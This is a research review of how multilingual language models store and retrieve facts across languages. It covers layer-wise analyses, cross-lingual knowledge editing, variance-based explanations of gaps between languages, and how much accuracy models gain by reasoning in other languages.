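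Mentioning the original name shrank the average gap between scripts by only about a quarter, from 6.5 to 5 points. The rest of the gap may come from later steps, or one mention of the name may not be enough for the model to retrieve the fact.

A shared script helps models connect names across languages, but they can also do so without one. In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) took English sentences such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced only the name with its equivalent in one of 52 other languages. In Llama 3 and the older XLM-R, script had more influence than language family or region on whether the prediction stayed the same. But a model similar to XLM-R, with a vocabulary of about 900,000 tokens compared with XLM-R's 250,000, was slightly more consistent, even though languages share fewer word fragments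 when the vocabulary is larger.

### Retrieving the fact and putting it into words

Researchers look at a model's layers to follow an answer as it forms. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, and after the last layer the model converts these numbers into a ranking of possible next tokens. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the numbers from an earlier layer, which gives a rough idea of what the model would output if it stopped there.

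Wang and colleagues used this method on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 32 layers, and on the smaller BLOOM-560M. For questions that Llama 2 answered correctly, the right answer began to climb the ranking around layer 12, both in English and in the language of the question. From layer 28, the English answer fell while the one in the question's language kept rising. The model apparently retrieved the answer first and switched to the language of the question in the last few layers.

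In the middle layers, the internal states for the same question in two languages were very similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means they point in the same direction). The similarity was lower when one question asked for the capital of Canada and the other for the capital of Spain, which suggests that the languages shared a representation of the answer as well as the type of question. The top-ranked tokens in Llama 2's middle layers were mostly English, even for Chinese questions. In BLOOM, whose training text was only 31% English, the top-ranked tokens came from a mixture of languages, mostly in Latin script.

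Wang and colleagues then looked at questions that the models got right in English but wrong in another language. The correct answer again rose in the middle layers, and the wrong one overtook it only in the final layers. For example, when asked in Spanish for the capital of the Netherlands, Llama 2 ranked Amsterdam first partway through its layers but answered The Hague.

If the final layers turn correct answers into wrong ones, bypassing them should improve accuracy. Wang and colleagues replaced these layers with a simple linear function fitted to correct answers. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM, so errors fell by only about 15% in each model.

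*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.2 3B on 2,862 facts in six languages and counted how often each kind of failure occurred. The model got 21.3% of the answers right. In 21.7% of its errors, the correct English answer formed around layer 21, but the model failed to convert it into the language of the question. In the other 78.3%, the correct English answer never formed.

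The two studies are compatible because they examined different errors. Wang and colleagues kept only questions that the model could answer in English, while Lu and colleagues counted all wrong answers, including those about facts that a model of this size may never have learned. Late losses therefore do occur, but they were a minority of the errors in the one model in which they were counted.

Even when no correct English answer forms, the fact may still be in the weights. Lu and colleagues made two adjustments to the model's internal activity. The first was the average difference between its activity when translating a word and when answering a factual question. Adding this difference at layer 21 raised the share of correct English answers that reached the output in the right language from 40% to 68%. The second, derived from prompts with worked examples, strengthened the retrieval step.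 Together the adjustments raised accuracy by 19 points on average. Neither was specific to a fact or a language, so the extra answers must have come from the model's own weights. Some may have been better guesses, since worked examples also clarify what kind of answer is expected.

Losses in the late layers also occur when there is apparently nothing to translate. In the experiment by Ai and colleagues, everything except the name was in English. Llama 3.1 8B became more consistent from the middle layers onwards but less consistent in the last layer. The foreign name may have drawn the model towards answering in the name's own language.

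### Do languages share one stored fact?

If the English word "Ottawa" appears in a model's middle layers while it processes a question in Chinese, the model seems to use the same stored fact for both languages. Alternatively, a model might store a separate copy for each language in which it learned the fact.

The best evidence for sharing between languages in a commercial model comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers broke the model's internal activity into features, components that often respond to one recognisable concept. In the parts of the computation that seemed to be multilingual, 20 of the 27 features were active in all three languages. When they replaced the features for "antonym" with features for "synonym"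 taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language.

The features active on whole paragraphs and on their translations overlapped most in the middle layers. The overlap was greater than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. But the shared features for "large" often had stronger direct connections to English words than to words in other languages, so English still had a privileged role. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that models form shared representations even when no language dominates their training text.

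But a model can learn from text in any language that large is the opposite of small. The result shows that languages can share concepts and operations, but it does not show that they share a fact recorded in only one of them. Lindsey and colleagues also got satisfying insight from the method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful cases as examples.

Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, edited a model's weights so that it gave a false answer in one language, then checked whether it gave the same false answer in 12 others. If the model stores a single copy of Alan Turing's birthplace, changing it through an English prompt should also change the answer in Russian.

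In open models with 7 billion parameters, edits made in one language carried over to another less often than correct answers did. Between languages with different scripts, 36% of the facts BLOOM got right in one language were also right in the other, but only 8.4% of edits carried over. Between languages with the same script, the figures for Mistral 7B were 54.7% and 37.6%. A model can therefore give the same answer in two languages even when editing it in one leaves the other unchanged.

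Ifergan and colleagues also found that, on average, the models knew 42.5% of the facts in at least one of 13 languages, compared with 27.6% in their best language. That is just over 50% more, although the potential increase given in the abstract is up to 150%. Part of the increase may be luck, since a model tested in 13 languages has 13 chances to be right.

Edits can also fail to carry over to other languages for reasons unrelated to where the model stores the fact. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, analysed these failures in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. The editing methods they studied treat part of a layer as a memory that takes in a "key", the internal representation of the subject, and returns a "value", information about that subject.

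Suppose an English edit changes the value by *r*₁ when the English key comes in. When the Hindi key comes in, the same edit changes the value by only α × *r*₁, where α depends on how well the Hindi key matches the English one. If *r*₂ is the change that an edit made directly in Hindi would produce, the shortfall is:

shortfall = *r*₂ − α × *r*₁

In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 21% of the English edit reached the German question (α = 0.21), but only 2.5% reached the Hindi question (α = 0.025). Most of *r*₂ was also at right angles to *r*₁, so a stronger English edit could not supply that part. Verma and colleagues then trained the model to represent the same subjects more similarly across languages. This raised α for Hindi to 0.62, but the edited answer became more likely than the original in only 50.2% of Hindi cases, up from 49.6%.

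They warn that these failures don't rule out shared representations, because an edit may change a different layer from the one that stores the fact. The failed edits that Ifergan and colleagues observed are therefore fairly weak evidence that models keep a separate copy of a fact for each language.

Another approach is to control which language a model can learn a fact from. Before training their 572-million-parameter English model on Persian, Oji and colleagues removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of their 500 test facts. Each test question had five possible answers.

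Of the facts the model got right in English, it got 39.9% right in Persian. Of those it got wrong in English, it got 24.4% right in Persian, close to the original English model's overall Persian score of 26.0%. Some facts evidently crossed from English into Persian, but most did not. When the researchers left the Persian text complete, the model got 59.7% of the facts it knew in English right in Persian too. Removing a similar amount of text at random had almost no effect on accuracy, so the drop came from removing the sentences about the test subjects.

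Transfer also depended on how often the English text mentioned the subject. With fewer than 1,000 mentions, the model's Persian answers were little better than guesses. With 100,000 to 10 million, it got 46–51% right.

The design makes recognising the name unusually hard, because the model has never seen it in Persian. When Oji and colleagues put the names back in neutral sentences, Persian accuracy fell from 32.4% to 28.0%. Seeing the Persian spelling was evidently not enough, perhaps because the neutral sentences gave the model no way to connect it with the English name.

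### Exam questions in mixed languages

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*, argue that models face a "crosslingual knowledge barrier", meaning that they struggle to use knowledge from one language to answer questions in another. They mixed languages within each question of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, so that answers learned separately in each language would not be enough. In one version, they translated the question and its four options into languages chosen at random from English, French, German, Spanish and Italian. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.8% on the English exam to 68.6% on this version.

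Part of this drop comes from a bias against options in a different language. Accuracy was lowest when only the correct option was in another language. When only one wrong option was in another language, models did better than on the English exam, apparently because they avoided that option. This bias could lower a model's score even if it had perfect access to its knowledge. Models also did better with a French question and English options, or the reverse, than with everything in French. That fits poorly with a knowledge barrier, since only the mixed versions require models to connect the two languages.

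The paper's second test avoids the problem of mixed options. Chua and colleagues trained models on English questions and answers about 200 invented authors, so the models could not have encountered them in any other language. Afterwards, the models answered questions about these authors best in English. But they had also scored best in English before training, when they knew nothing about the authors, so the scores partly reflect their general skill in each language. A competing account attributes the gaps between languages to response variance rather than a barrier between them.

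### One store or several?

The table compares how well each picture explains the main observations.

| Observation | Models | Separate store for each language | One store with unequal access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The English answer appears partway through a question in another language | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B | Hard to explain | Expected |
| Languages share features for concepts and operations | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Possible, if only the facts are separate | Expected |
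| Edits rarely carry over between scripts | Open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters | Expected | Possible, if edits miss the place where the fact is stored |
| Asking in the source language has no significant advantage over another language with the same script | Open models of about 30 to 235 billion parameters | Hard to explain, unless stores follow scripts | Expected |
| The original name helps mainly across scripts | Three open models of over 100 billion parameters | Possible, if the name gives access to the source language's store | Expected |
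| Facts about often-mentioned subjects transfer better from English to Persian | One model of 572 million parameters | Hard to explain | Expected, if stronger associations are easier to reach |

Completely separate stores for each language fit the evidence worst, because some facts transfer between languages even when researchers control the training text. A single shared store that is easier to access from some languages than others explains more of the evidence, but a mixture of shared and separate storage seems most likely to me. A model trained on text that names the capital of France in thirty languages may well have learned that fact several times. If a fact appears only in Hebrew text, the model can have learned it only from Hebrew, and when asked in another language it either retrieves the fact or fails to.

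The difference matters for testing because an English question with the right prompt could reveal such a fact if access is the problem, whereas only a question in the source language could if each language had its own sealed store. The experiment with original names supports the access explanation, because the models reasoned in English and the name was the only addition. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) also found that working through other languages recovers facts that a model misses in the language of the question, even when Wikipedia records them in that language.

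Apart from Anthropic's study, the work on internal activity and editing used open models with at most 13 billion parameters. Today's leading models may share more between languages, as Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than a smaller model did. But size alone has not removed the script barrier. Qwen3-235B, the largest model Bandarkar and colleagues tested, still scored 26.0% on ECLeKTic when the scripts differed and 32.8% when they matched.

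## Is a missed fact absent, or only answered unreliably?

Gemini 2.5 Flash confidently gives the right founding year, 1992, for the Indian sports organisation Kreeda Bharti when asked in Hindi, but often gives a different year when asked in Hebrew. The question comes from ECLeKTic, which covers topics that had a Wikipedia article in only one language, in this case Hindi.

*Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint*, by Vihari Piratla and colleagues at Google, uses this example to distinguish between two explanations. If the model doesn't recognise the name in Hebrew, its answers should be unrelated to 1992 and could fall anywhere from antiquity to the present. If it recognises the name but recalls the year less confidently, its answers should scatter around 1992, perhaps by 30 years either way. The researchers plotted the model's answers in three other languages and found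 that the years varied widely but averaged close to 1992. They conclude that most of the gap between languages comes from variance in the model's responses, and little from facts that don't transfer.

The example alone is weak evidence, because a model that had only inferred from the name that the organisation is modern and Indian would also guess years in the late twentieth century. A better test is whether 1992 is the most common single answer in Hebrew, which is what the paper's formal model depends on.

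### Flatter scores or different scores

The model treats each response as a draw from a list of possible answers, with translations of the same answer merged into one. Each possible answer *k* has a score *z*ₖ. In the source language, its probability is

*p*ₖ = e^(α × *z*ₖ) / (sum of e^(α × *z*ⱼ) over all answers *j*)

The scale α controls how strongly the top answer dominates. If α is large, the model gives that answer almost every time, and if α is close to zero, it picks almost at random.

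If the error in the target language is unbiased, the scores are the same but the scale is smaller, which makes the probabilities flatter. 1992 is still the most likely year, but other years come up more often. If the error is biased, the scores are different and another answer, such as 1980, has the highest score.

A single answer in each language can't distinguish unbiased error from biased error. Suppose 90% of a model's Hindi answers are 1992. With unbiased error, 30% of its Hebrew answers might be 1992, with no other year above 5%. With biased error, 60% might be 1980 and 30% might be 1992. In both cases, one Hindi answer and one Hebrew answer match about 27% of the time. But if we ask many times in each language, the most common Hindi answer is 1992 in both cases, while the most common Hebrew answer is 1992 with unbiased error and 1980 with biased error.

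Piratla and colleagues prove the unbiased half of this by asking how agreement changes as both distributions become sharper. Agreement is the chance that one draw from each language gives the same answer. Its rate of change is

agreement × [(*S*₁ − *S*₀) + (*T*₁ − *T*₀)]

*S*₀ is the average source-language score of all source answers, and *S*₁ is the average for the answers on which the two languages agree. *T*₀ and *T*₁ are the same averages for the target language. With unbiased error, the answers rank in the same order in both languages, so the answers on which they agree tend to have high scores. The differences *S*₁ − *S*₀ and *T*₁ − *T*₀ are then both positive, and agreement rises.

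The proof for biased error is weaker, since it only shows that an upper limit on agreement falls. Agreement itself can rise at first. Suppose a model gives 1992 in 30% of its Hindi answers and 1991 in 25%, the shares are reversed in Hebrew, and the rest are spread thinly over 45 other years. Single answers match about 15% of the time. The most common answers out of ten match nearly half the time, because ten samples are enough to rule out most of the other years but not to separate the two leading ones reliably. Agreement falls towards zero only with far more samples, so a researcher who takes ten could mistake this kind of bias for variance.

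### How much accuracy flatter scores can cost

The paper's third proposition concerns confidence, which means the probability of the most likely answer. Let *c* be the confidence in the source language, *m* the number of possible answers, and γ the target scale divided by the source scale. If the error is unbiased, then

target confidence ≥ 1 / (1 + (*m* − 1)^(1−γ) × ((1 − *c*)/*c*)^γ)

The bound comes from dividing the probability of each wrong answer by that of the top answer. In the source language, these ratios add up to (1 − *c*)/*c*. Flattening raises each ratio to the power γ, which makes small ratios larger. The new total is greatest when all the wrong answers are equally likely, and that worst case gives the bound.

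With 100 possible answers, γ = 0.5 and a source confidence *c* of 0.9, (1 − *c*)/*c* is 1/9, whose square root is 1/3. The square root of 99 is about 9.95, so the bound is 1/(1 + 3.32), or 0.23. The table also gives results for two higher confidence levels and for the most favourable case, in which a single wrong answer holds all the remaining probability.

| Confidence in the source language | Guaranteed minimum in the target language | With only one wrong answer in play |
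|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.999 | 0.76 | 0.97 |

A model could therefore answer correctly 90% of the time in Hindi and 23% of the time in Hebrew, a gap of 67 points, without lacking the fact in either language. In Hebrew, 1992 would be about 30 times as likely as any other single year. It would win a vote among ten Hebrew answers almost 70% of the time, and a vote among fifty nearly always. So a gap that remains after ten samples doesn't prove bias either.

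The ratio of 0.5 is only an illustration. With γ = 0.9, the guaranteed minimum for a source confidence of 0.9 is 0.82. The proposition shows that variance alone could produce a large gap, but experiments are needed to measure how much of the real gap it produces.

### Ten answers to each question

Piratla and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, sampling ten answers to each question in each language. They used ECLeKTic and about 2,000 of the mixed-language exam questions from Chua and colleagues, for which the ordinary exam questions served as the source version.

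ECLeKTic answers are free text, so the researchers converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning. They then measured the distance between the average embeddings in the source and target languages. For the exam, they compared how often the model chose each of the four options in the two languages. In both tests, the differences shrank as the number of samples grew from one to ten. The researchers estimate that about 90% of cases on ECLeKTic and 95% on the exam are unbiased.

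About 18% of ECLeKTic questions ask for a year, which a simple program can extract without embeddings. On these questions, the average source and target years moved closer together with more samples. After ten samples, the difference in accuracy between source and target was no longer statistically significant for three of the four models tested. But there are only about 70 such questions, so a real gap of several points could easily go undetected.

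The researchers also found that the most common answers in the two languages matched more often when the model was more confident in its source-language answer. At the highest confidence, the gap almost disappeared. The third proposition predicts this, but another possible explanation is that the model is most confident about facts that its training text records in several languages. Questions about those facts would be easier to answer in every language.

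Piratla and colleagues have some evidence against the idea that a model misses a fact in a language because the web in that language lacks it. Across six languages with different scripts, the number of languages in which a name appears on the web was a poor predictor of the number in which the model answered correctly. For example, the name Pavagadh, a hill in India, appears online only in Hindi, English and Korean, but the model correctly answered which part of a goddess's body fell there in Hindu legend in almost every language.

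They also tried to reduce variance within a single prompt by adding translations of the question into up to five other languages. They left out any translation in the source language's script to avoid giving away the original name. The table shows accuracy on ECLeKTic with the question alone and with five translations.

| Model | Source, question alone | Target, question alone | Source, with translations | Target, with translations | Change in knowledge gap (points) |
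|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.9% | 49.0% | 57.6% | 54.5% | 10.9 to 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7% | 58.9% | 66.9% | 63.7% | 8.8 to 3.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.1% | 36.3% | 39.8% | 41.5% | 3.8 to −1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 58.6% | 65.9% | 62.5% | 6.0 to 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.3% | 30.9% | 51.4% | 42.9% | 13.4 to 8.5 |

Target accuracy rose by 4 to 12 points, while source accuracy barely changed except in DeepSeek-R1. The translations may steady the model's answers, but they could also produce the same gains by helping it recognise names. Each translation spells the name differently, and a model that fails to recognise it in Hebrew letters may recognise it in Latin ones.

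The gains also did not hold for every kind of language pair. For questions that crossed between Hebrew and Indonesian, which the researchers class as low-resource, five translations lowered the share that GPT-5 got right in both languages from 46.6% to 31.0%, and the share for GPT-5-mini from 26.8% to 14.6%. This subset is small, but these large drops fit poorly with the researchers' statement that all the results by resource level agree with their analysis.

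The paper calls this share a "transfer score", but Goldman and colleagues call it overall success. The mismatch in definitions explains nearly all of the gap between the paper's 51.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro over all language pairs and the 77.0% transfer score that Google published. The paper's 51.3% is close to Google's overall success figure of 52.6%, and dividing 51.3% by the model's source accuracy of 67.7% gives a transfer score of about 76%.

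### Why zero temperature is not a vote

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At zero, the model should always take the most probable next token and give the same answer every time. Piratla and colleagues found that using a temperature of zero to remove variance introduced bias, and that voting at the default temperature worked better. They also point out that a setting of zero may not be applied as zero, since DeepSeek-V3 converts it to 0.3.

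Part of the reason may be that choosing the most probable token at each step doesn't always produce the most probable answer. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes greedy decoding, which works this way, from beam search, which approximates the most probable whole sequence.

Suppose a model writes the first three digits of a year as one token and the last digit as another. It gives "198" a probability of 45%, spread evenly over the ten years of that decade, and "199" a probability of 40%, almost all of it on 1992, the correct year. Greedy decoding starts with "198" and gives a wrong year every time. Taking the most common answer from many samples gives 1992, because no year in the 1980s gets more than 4.5%. An evaluator who sets the temperature to zero to make a test repeatable could therefore record a wrong answer even though the model's most common sampled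 answer is right.

Near misses of this kind occur in real models. Sok and colleagues used greedy decoding and gave models the correct first token of answers they had gotten wrong. This fixed about two-thirds of the errors when that token had been the model's second to fifth choice, but fewer than a third when it had ranked below the top thousand. To check that the token did more than hint at the answer, they also gave models incorrect openings of the same answer type and prior probability. The models continued the correct openings more confidently.

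### How far to trust the 90% and 95%

The ECLeKTic estimate depends on distances between averaged embeddings, which tend to shrink with more samples even when the error is biased. Suppose a model always outputs 1992 in Hindi, while its Hebrew answers average 1900 with a standard deviation of 50 years. The typical distance between the Hindi and Hebrew averages falls from about 105 years with one Hebrew answer to 93 with ten, though the Hebrew answers are no closer to being right. An earlier version of the paper would have counted this question as unbiased, because its test was whether the distance shrank between one sample and ten.

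The final distance is a better sign of agreement. Piratla and colleagues compare it with the average distance between answers that a model judge marked correct, with a band of uncertainty around that average. The band is wide because embeddings reflect an answer's language and phrasing as well as its meaning. The researchers found that the two main directions of variation in their embeddings often reflected the script. By this measure, "1992" in a Hindi sentence and "1993" in a Hebrew one may be as close as two correct answers.

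The exam doesn't use embeddings, but its estimate still overstates agreement. When the leading option differs between the two versions of a question, the researchers count only the difference in probability for the option that led in the source version. If option A gets 60% in the source version, but in the mixed version it gets 40% and option C gets 60%, the question counts as one-fifth of a mismatch. With four options, unrelated guesses would also agree a quarter of the time.

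Both estimates also cover all the questions, not just those that produce the gap. Suppose that 80 out of 100 questions have no problem in either language, 15 get unreliable answers in the target language, and 5 get a different top answer. The unbiased share is 95%, but bias affects a quarter of the 20 questions with a problem.

GPT-5-mini misses about 60% of ECLeKTic questions even in the source language, so those questions can't show transfer. If it gives the same wrong answer in Hindi and Hebrew, the error counts as unbiased under the paper's definition, but no correct knowledge has transferred. A stronger test would use only questions that the model answers correctly and confidently in the source language, draw many more than ten samples in the target language, and report how often the right answer is the most common one.

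Some of the remaining cases of bias come from translation errors rather than missing facts. Piratla and colleagues found such errors when they examined a few questions on which the model's answers still differed between languages after ten samples. In one Chinese question, the "Rock Basement" festival had become "Rock Cellar", and the model answered correctly when given the original name.

### Weak access and missing facts

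Even if 90% is too high, the paper makes a good case that a model can answer wrongly in the target language and still be able to recall the fact in that language. When 1992 is the most common answer in Hebrew and too specific to be the obvious guess, the model must be connecting the Hebrew name to what it learned in Hindi, which it could not do if its facts were stored separately for each language.

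The result would not rule out the weaker kind of knowledge barrier that Chua and colleagues describe, because a model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 23% clearly often fails to use facts it has stored. It also would not explain why the scores flatten. Piratla and colleagues say that the cause is unclear, but one of their experiments suggests that names are involved. When they kept the names in their original form in the translated questions, the Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60–70% of the lost accuracy, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant. A weak link between a name's Hebrew spelling and the concept could easily flatten the scores, so variance may often result from poor name recognition.

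That is a larger recovery than Bandarkar and colleagues found, but they tested different models and put the name in the model's reasoning rather than in the question.

Biased error doesn't prove that a fact is absent either. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) asked three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters factual questions in English, without letting them reason first. Taking the most common of 32 answers improved accuracy only slightly, because the right answer often had some probability but wasn't the most likely one. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to questions that shared no facts with the test.

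After this training, the models correctly answered about 52% of the previously missed questions that had 9 to 16 correct answers among 128 samples, and 6–13% of those that had none. Some of these correct answers may be better guesses, but Yang and colleagues reasonably conclude that zero correct answers in 128 tries does not prove a fact is missing.

Rare facts seem especially prone to this. Calderon and colleagues found that leading models held rare facts only a few points less often than popular ones, while the difference in recall often exceeded 25 points. Many of the facts in ECLeKTic are presumably rare too. The model in the worked example would fail their recall test in Hebrew, where it is right less than half the time, even though the correct answer, 1992, is by far its most common one.

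Sampling more answers in the same language can reveal a fact of this kind, but it doesn't reliably improve the score. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, at least one of thirteen reasoned answers in the question's own language was correct for 76.1% of general facts. A vote among the thirteen was correct for 61.2%, about the same as a single reasoned answer (62.1%).

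## How much more does a model answer correctly when it works in other languages?

Letting a model work in other languages can raise its accuracy by about 20 percentage points compared with simply asking it the question. Without a search engine or extra training, Elisha Diskind and colleagues raised accuracy from 54.6% to 75.0% on general facts in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*. They also raised it from 38.4% to 59.3% on ECLeKTic, whose facts each come from one language edition of Wikipedia.

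When the model worked in other languages, it could also reason and make thirteen attempts at each question, which can help in a single language too. With reasoning and thirteen attempts in the question's own language, it answered 61.2% of questions correctly on general facts and 50.6% on local ones. By that comparison, changing the language added about 14 points on general facts and 9 on local ones.

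### From a plain question to thirteen paths

The general facts come from CLIKE, a dataset that Ifergan and colleagues built for experiments on editing facts. Diskind and colleagues used about 2,000 of its entities to make roughly 18,000 questions in 13 languages. Wikipedia covers these facts in all the languages tested, so a model that misses one in Bengali may well have seen it in Bengali text. ECLeKTic questions, by contrast, usually require a model to recall in one language a fact it learned in another.

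The table shows the main strategies. The instructions were always in the language of the question, so a Japanese question came with Japanese instructions even when the model had to work in English.

| Strategy | What the model does | CLIKE | ECLeKTic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | Answers directly | 54.6% | 38.4% |
| Same-language reasoning | Thinks in the language of the question, then answers | 62.1% | 44.6% |
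| English pivot | Translates the question into English, answers it, and translates the answer back | 66.2% | 47.6% |
| Origin-aware choice | Considers where the fact probably comes from, picks a language, translates the question into it, and reasons there step by step | 70.4% | 53.1% |
| Thirteen origin-aware paths | Does the same thirteen times, after which a model settles on one answer | 75.0% | 59.3% |

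Same-language reasoning scored about 7 points higher than the plain question on CLIKE and 6 points higher on ECLeKTic. The English pivot scored 12 and 9 points higher, and origin-aware choice scored 16 and 15 points higher.

Diskind and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B, and all of them improved on ECLeKTic. The detailed tables have no model labels, but their error margins are about the size expected from a single model.

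Models that think before answering may gain less from working in another language, because they often reason in English anyway. Diskind and colleagues switched off Gemini 2.5 Flash's built-in thinking so that they could read its reasoning. Piratla and colleagues tried an English pivot on ECLeKTic with five models that think. In four of them, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy in the target languages changed by between −1 and +2 points. Only DeepSeek-R1 improved much, from 30.9% to 42.4%.

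### Reasoning or language?

Origin-aware choice raised accuracy more than twice as much as same-language reasoning did, with about the same compute. Diskind and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes mainly from the change of language rather than the reasoning. A result on CLIKE with a simpler prompt supports this. The prompt contained instructions to choose the language in which the information was most likely to exist, translate the question and answer it, but no request for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy was 70.6%, as good as with the longer prompt.

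The gap between reasoning in a question's own language and translating it into English varies by language. Reasoning in Bengali barely changed accuracy on Bengali questions (44.4% to 44.8%), but translating them into English raised it to 61.2%. For Chinese questions, reasoning in Chinese raised accuracy from 37.3% to 53.4%, nearly matching the 54.3% from translating them into English.

In one published example, a model was asked in Italian where the legal scholar Rubén Saúl Stiglitz earned his law degree. Working in English, it answered the University of Buenos Aires. When it was free to pick the language, it chose Spanish as the best option based on his name and correctly answered the National University of La Plata.

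In another example, a Japanese question asked which company built the Preconsa district. When working in English, the model misread the name as "Prikon" and found nothing. When working in Spanish, it recovered the spelling "Preconsa" and named the company PRECONSA. The original spelling practically contains the answer, so this success shows that the model recognised the name, but not that it recalled who built the district. Diskind and colleagues picked these examples from cases where English failed and another language succeeded, so the examples show how the method can help but not how often it does.

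Answering in two languages within a single response did not help. When the prompt asked for one answer in a chosen language and another in English, the two answers matched in 99% of cases. The model apparently repeated its first answer, so getting an independent second answer requires a separate attempt.

### Why free choice beat the true source language

ECLeKTic records the language of the Wikipedia article behind each question, so Diskind and colleagues could also tell the model which language to use. This gave 51.0%, compared with 53.1% for origin-aware choice, in which the model guesses the source language. It seems odd that guessing would work better.

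Most of the difference probably comes from the prompts. The origin-aware prompt includes instructions to consider where the fact comes from and to reason step by step. The printed prompt for working in a given language includes only instructions to give a translation and an answer. When the model chose a language without the extra reasoning, it scored about 50%, no better than with the true source language.

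Thinking about the fact's origin may also help directly, because a model that has inferred that Stiglitz is probably Argentine has fewer universities to consider. The language of the only Wikipedia article is not always the best one to use, since a German article about a Korean musician might record facts that appear more often in Korean text. But a 2-point difference, with a standard error of 0.7 points on each score, is weak evidence that models choose a better language than the labeled one.

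### Is there a best language for each topic?

In *Language Specific Knowledge*, Agarwal, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025) tried to find the best language for each topic in advance. They define language-specific knowledge as knowledge that a model seems to reach more easily, or represent more accurately, in a particular language, which they call the expert language. (Aggarwal and colleagues, who wrote the questions about thirteen countries, are a different group.)

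One method sorts training questions into topics by similarity of meaning. The model answers each topic's questions in 16 languages, and the language with the highest average accuracy becomes the topic's expert language. For a new question, the method finds the closest topic and has the model reason in that topic's expert language.

Agarwal and colleagues tested nine open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on three multiple-choice datasets. On CultureAtlas, which covers customs around the world, choosing a language by topic beat the best alternative by 10.4%. This is a relative gain, so a score of 50% would become about 55%. On the other two datasets, the method beat English by 23.6% and 11.9%, but using one well-chosen language for every question worked about as well.

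The expert languages often had no obvious connection to the topic. For one group of questions about Chinese customs, different models did best in Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Chinese. In some topics, several languages tied for first. Chinese should have had a clearer lead if models did best in the language in which they had learned the facts. A model can also do best in a language because it follows instructions better in it or because the translation is clearer.

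On BLEnD, a dataset of four-option questions about everyday customs, Gemma 3 12B scored 24% in English and 51% when it chose the language itself. Random guessing would score 25%, so the English result looks more like a problem with the prompt or the answer format than a lack of knowledge.

When Agarwal and colleagues let the models choose which language to work in, most defaulted to English and did no better than with English alone. Diskind and colleagues had much more success letting models choose, perhaps because most of their models were larger and their origin-aware prompt included a warning that the knowledge might not be in English.

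Two more recent studies suggest that the best language depends on both the question and the model. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) reports that on questions unrelated to any culture, models did better in English than in each of 13 other languages. The gap for French and Chinese was about half the average. On questions about particular regions, *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) reports that four leading models scored 4.3 to 9.7 points higher in the original language than in English, but 18 of 20 open-weight models did better in English.

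Even the leading models answered some regional questions correctly in English but not in the original language. These made up 27% to 39% of the regional questions they got right in exactly one of the two languages. A model working in only one language, even the local one, therefore misses some facts that it can give in another.

### English and Chinese questions compared

The gain varies widely around the average from language to language. The table gives results for English and Chinese questions. The last three rows show how often at least one answer in a set was correct, whether or not the model would have picked it.

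| Measure | CLIKE, English | CLIKE, Chinese | ECLeKTic, English | ECLeKTic, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 66.5% | 37.3% | 44.5% | 36.7% |
| One reasoned answer in the question's language | 72.6% | 53.4% | 49.2% | 48.7% |
| Thirteen origin-aware paths, one answer chosen | 77.7% | 66.6% | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Any of thirteen answers in the question's language | 84.0% | 63.6% | 75.0% | 73.7% |
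| Any answer when each path uses a different language | 87.2% | 80.1% | 78.6% | 80.2% |
| Any of thirteen origin-aware paths | 86.8% | 79.7% | 83.9% | 84.1% |

On CLIKE, thirteen origin-aware paths raised accuracy by 11 points for English questions and 29 points for Chinese ones, narrowing the gap between the two languages from 29 points to 11. In both languages, a single reasoned answer accounted for just over half of the gain. Accuracy in Hindi hardly changed (65.1% to 65.6%). Comparisons between languages are approximate because the questions aren't exactly the same. Judging by the error margins, English has about ten times as many questions as Hindi.

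Measuring how often at least one answer is right separates the effect of more attempts from the effect of more languages. Thirteen attempts in English produced a correct answer to 84.0% of English CLIKE questions, and spreading the attempts across languages added only 3 percentage points. In Chinese, thirteen attempts reached 63.6%, and using other languages added more than 16 points. Thirteen attempts in English were therefore enough for the model to produce most of the facts it could produce in any of the languages, but the same number in Chinese missed many of them.

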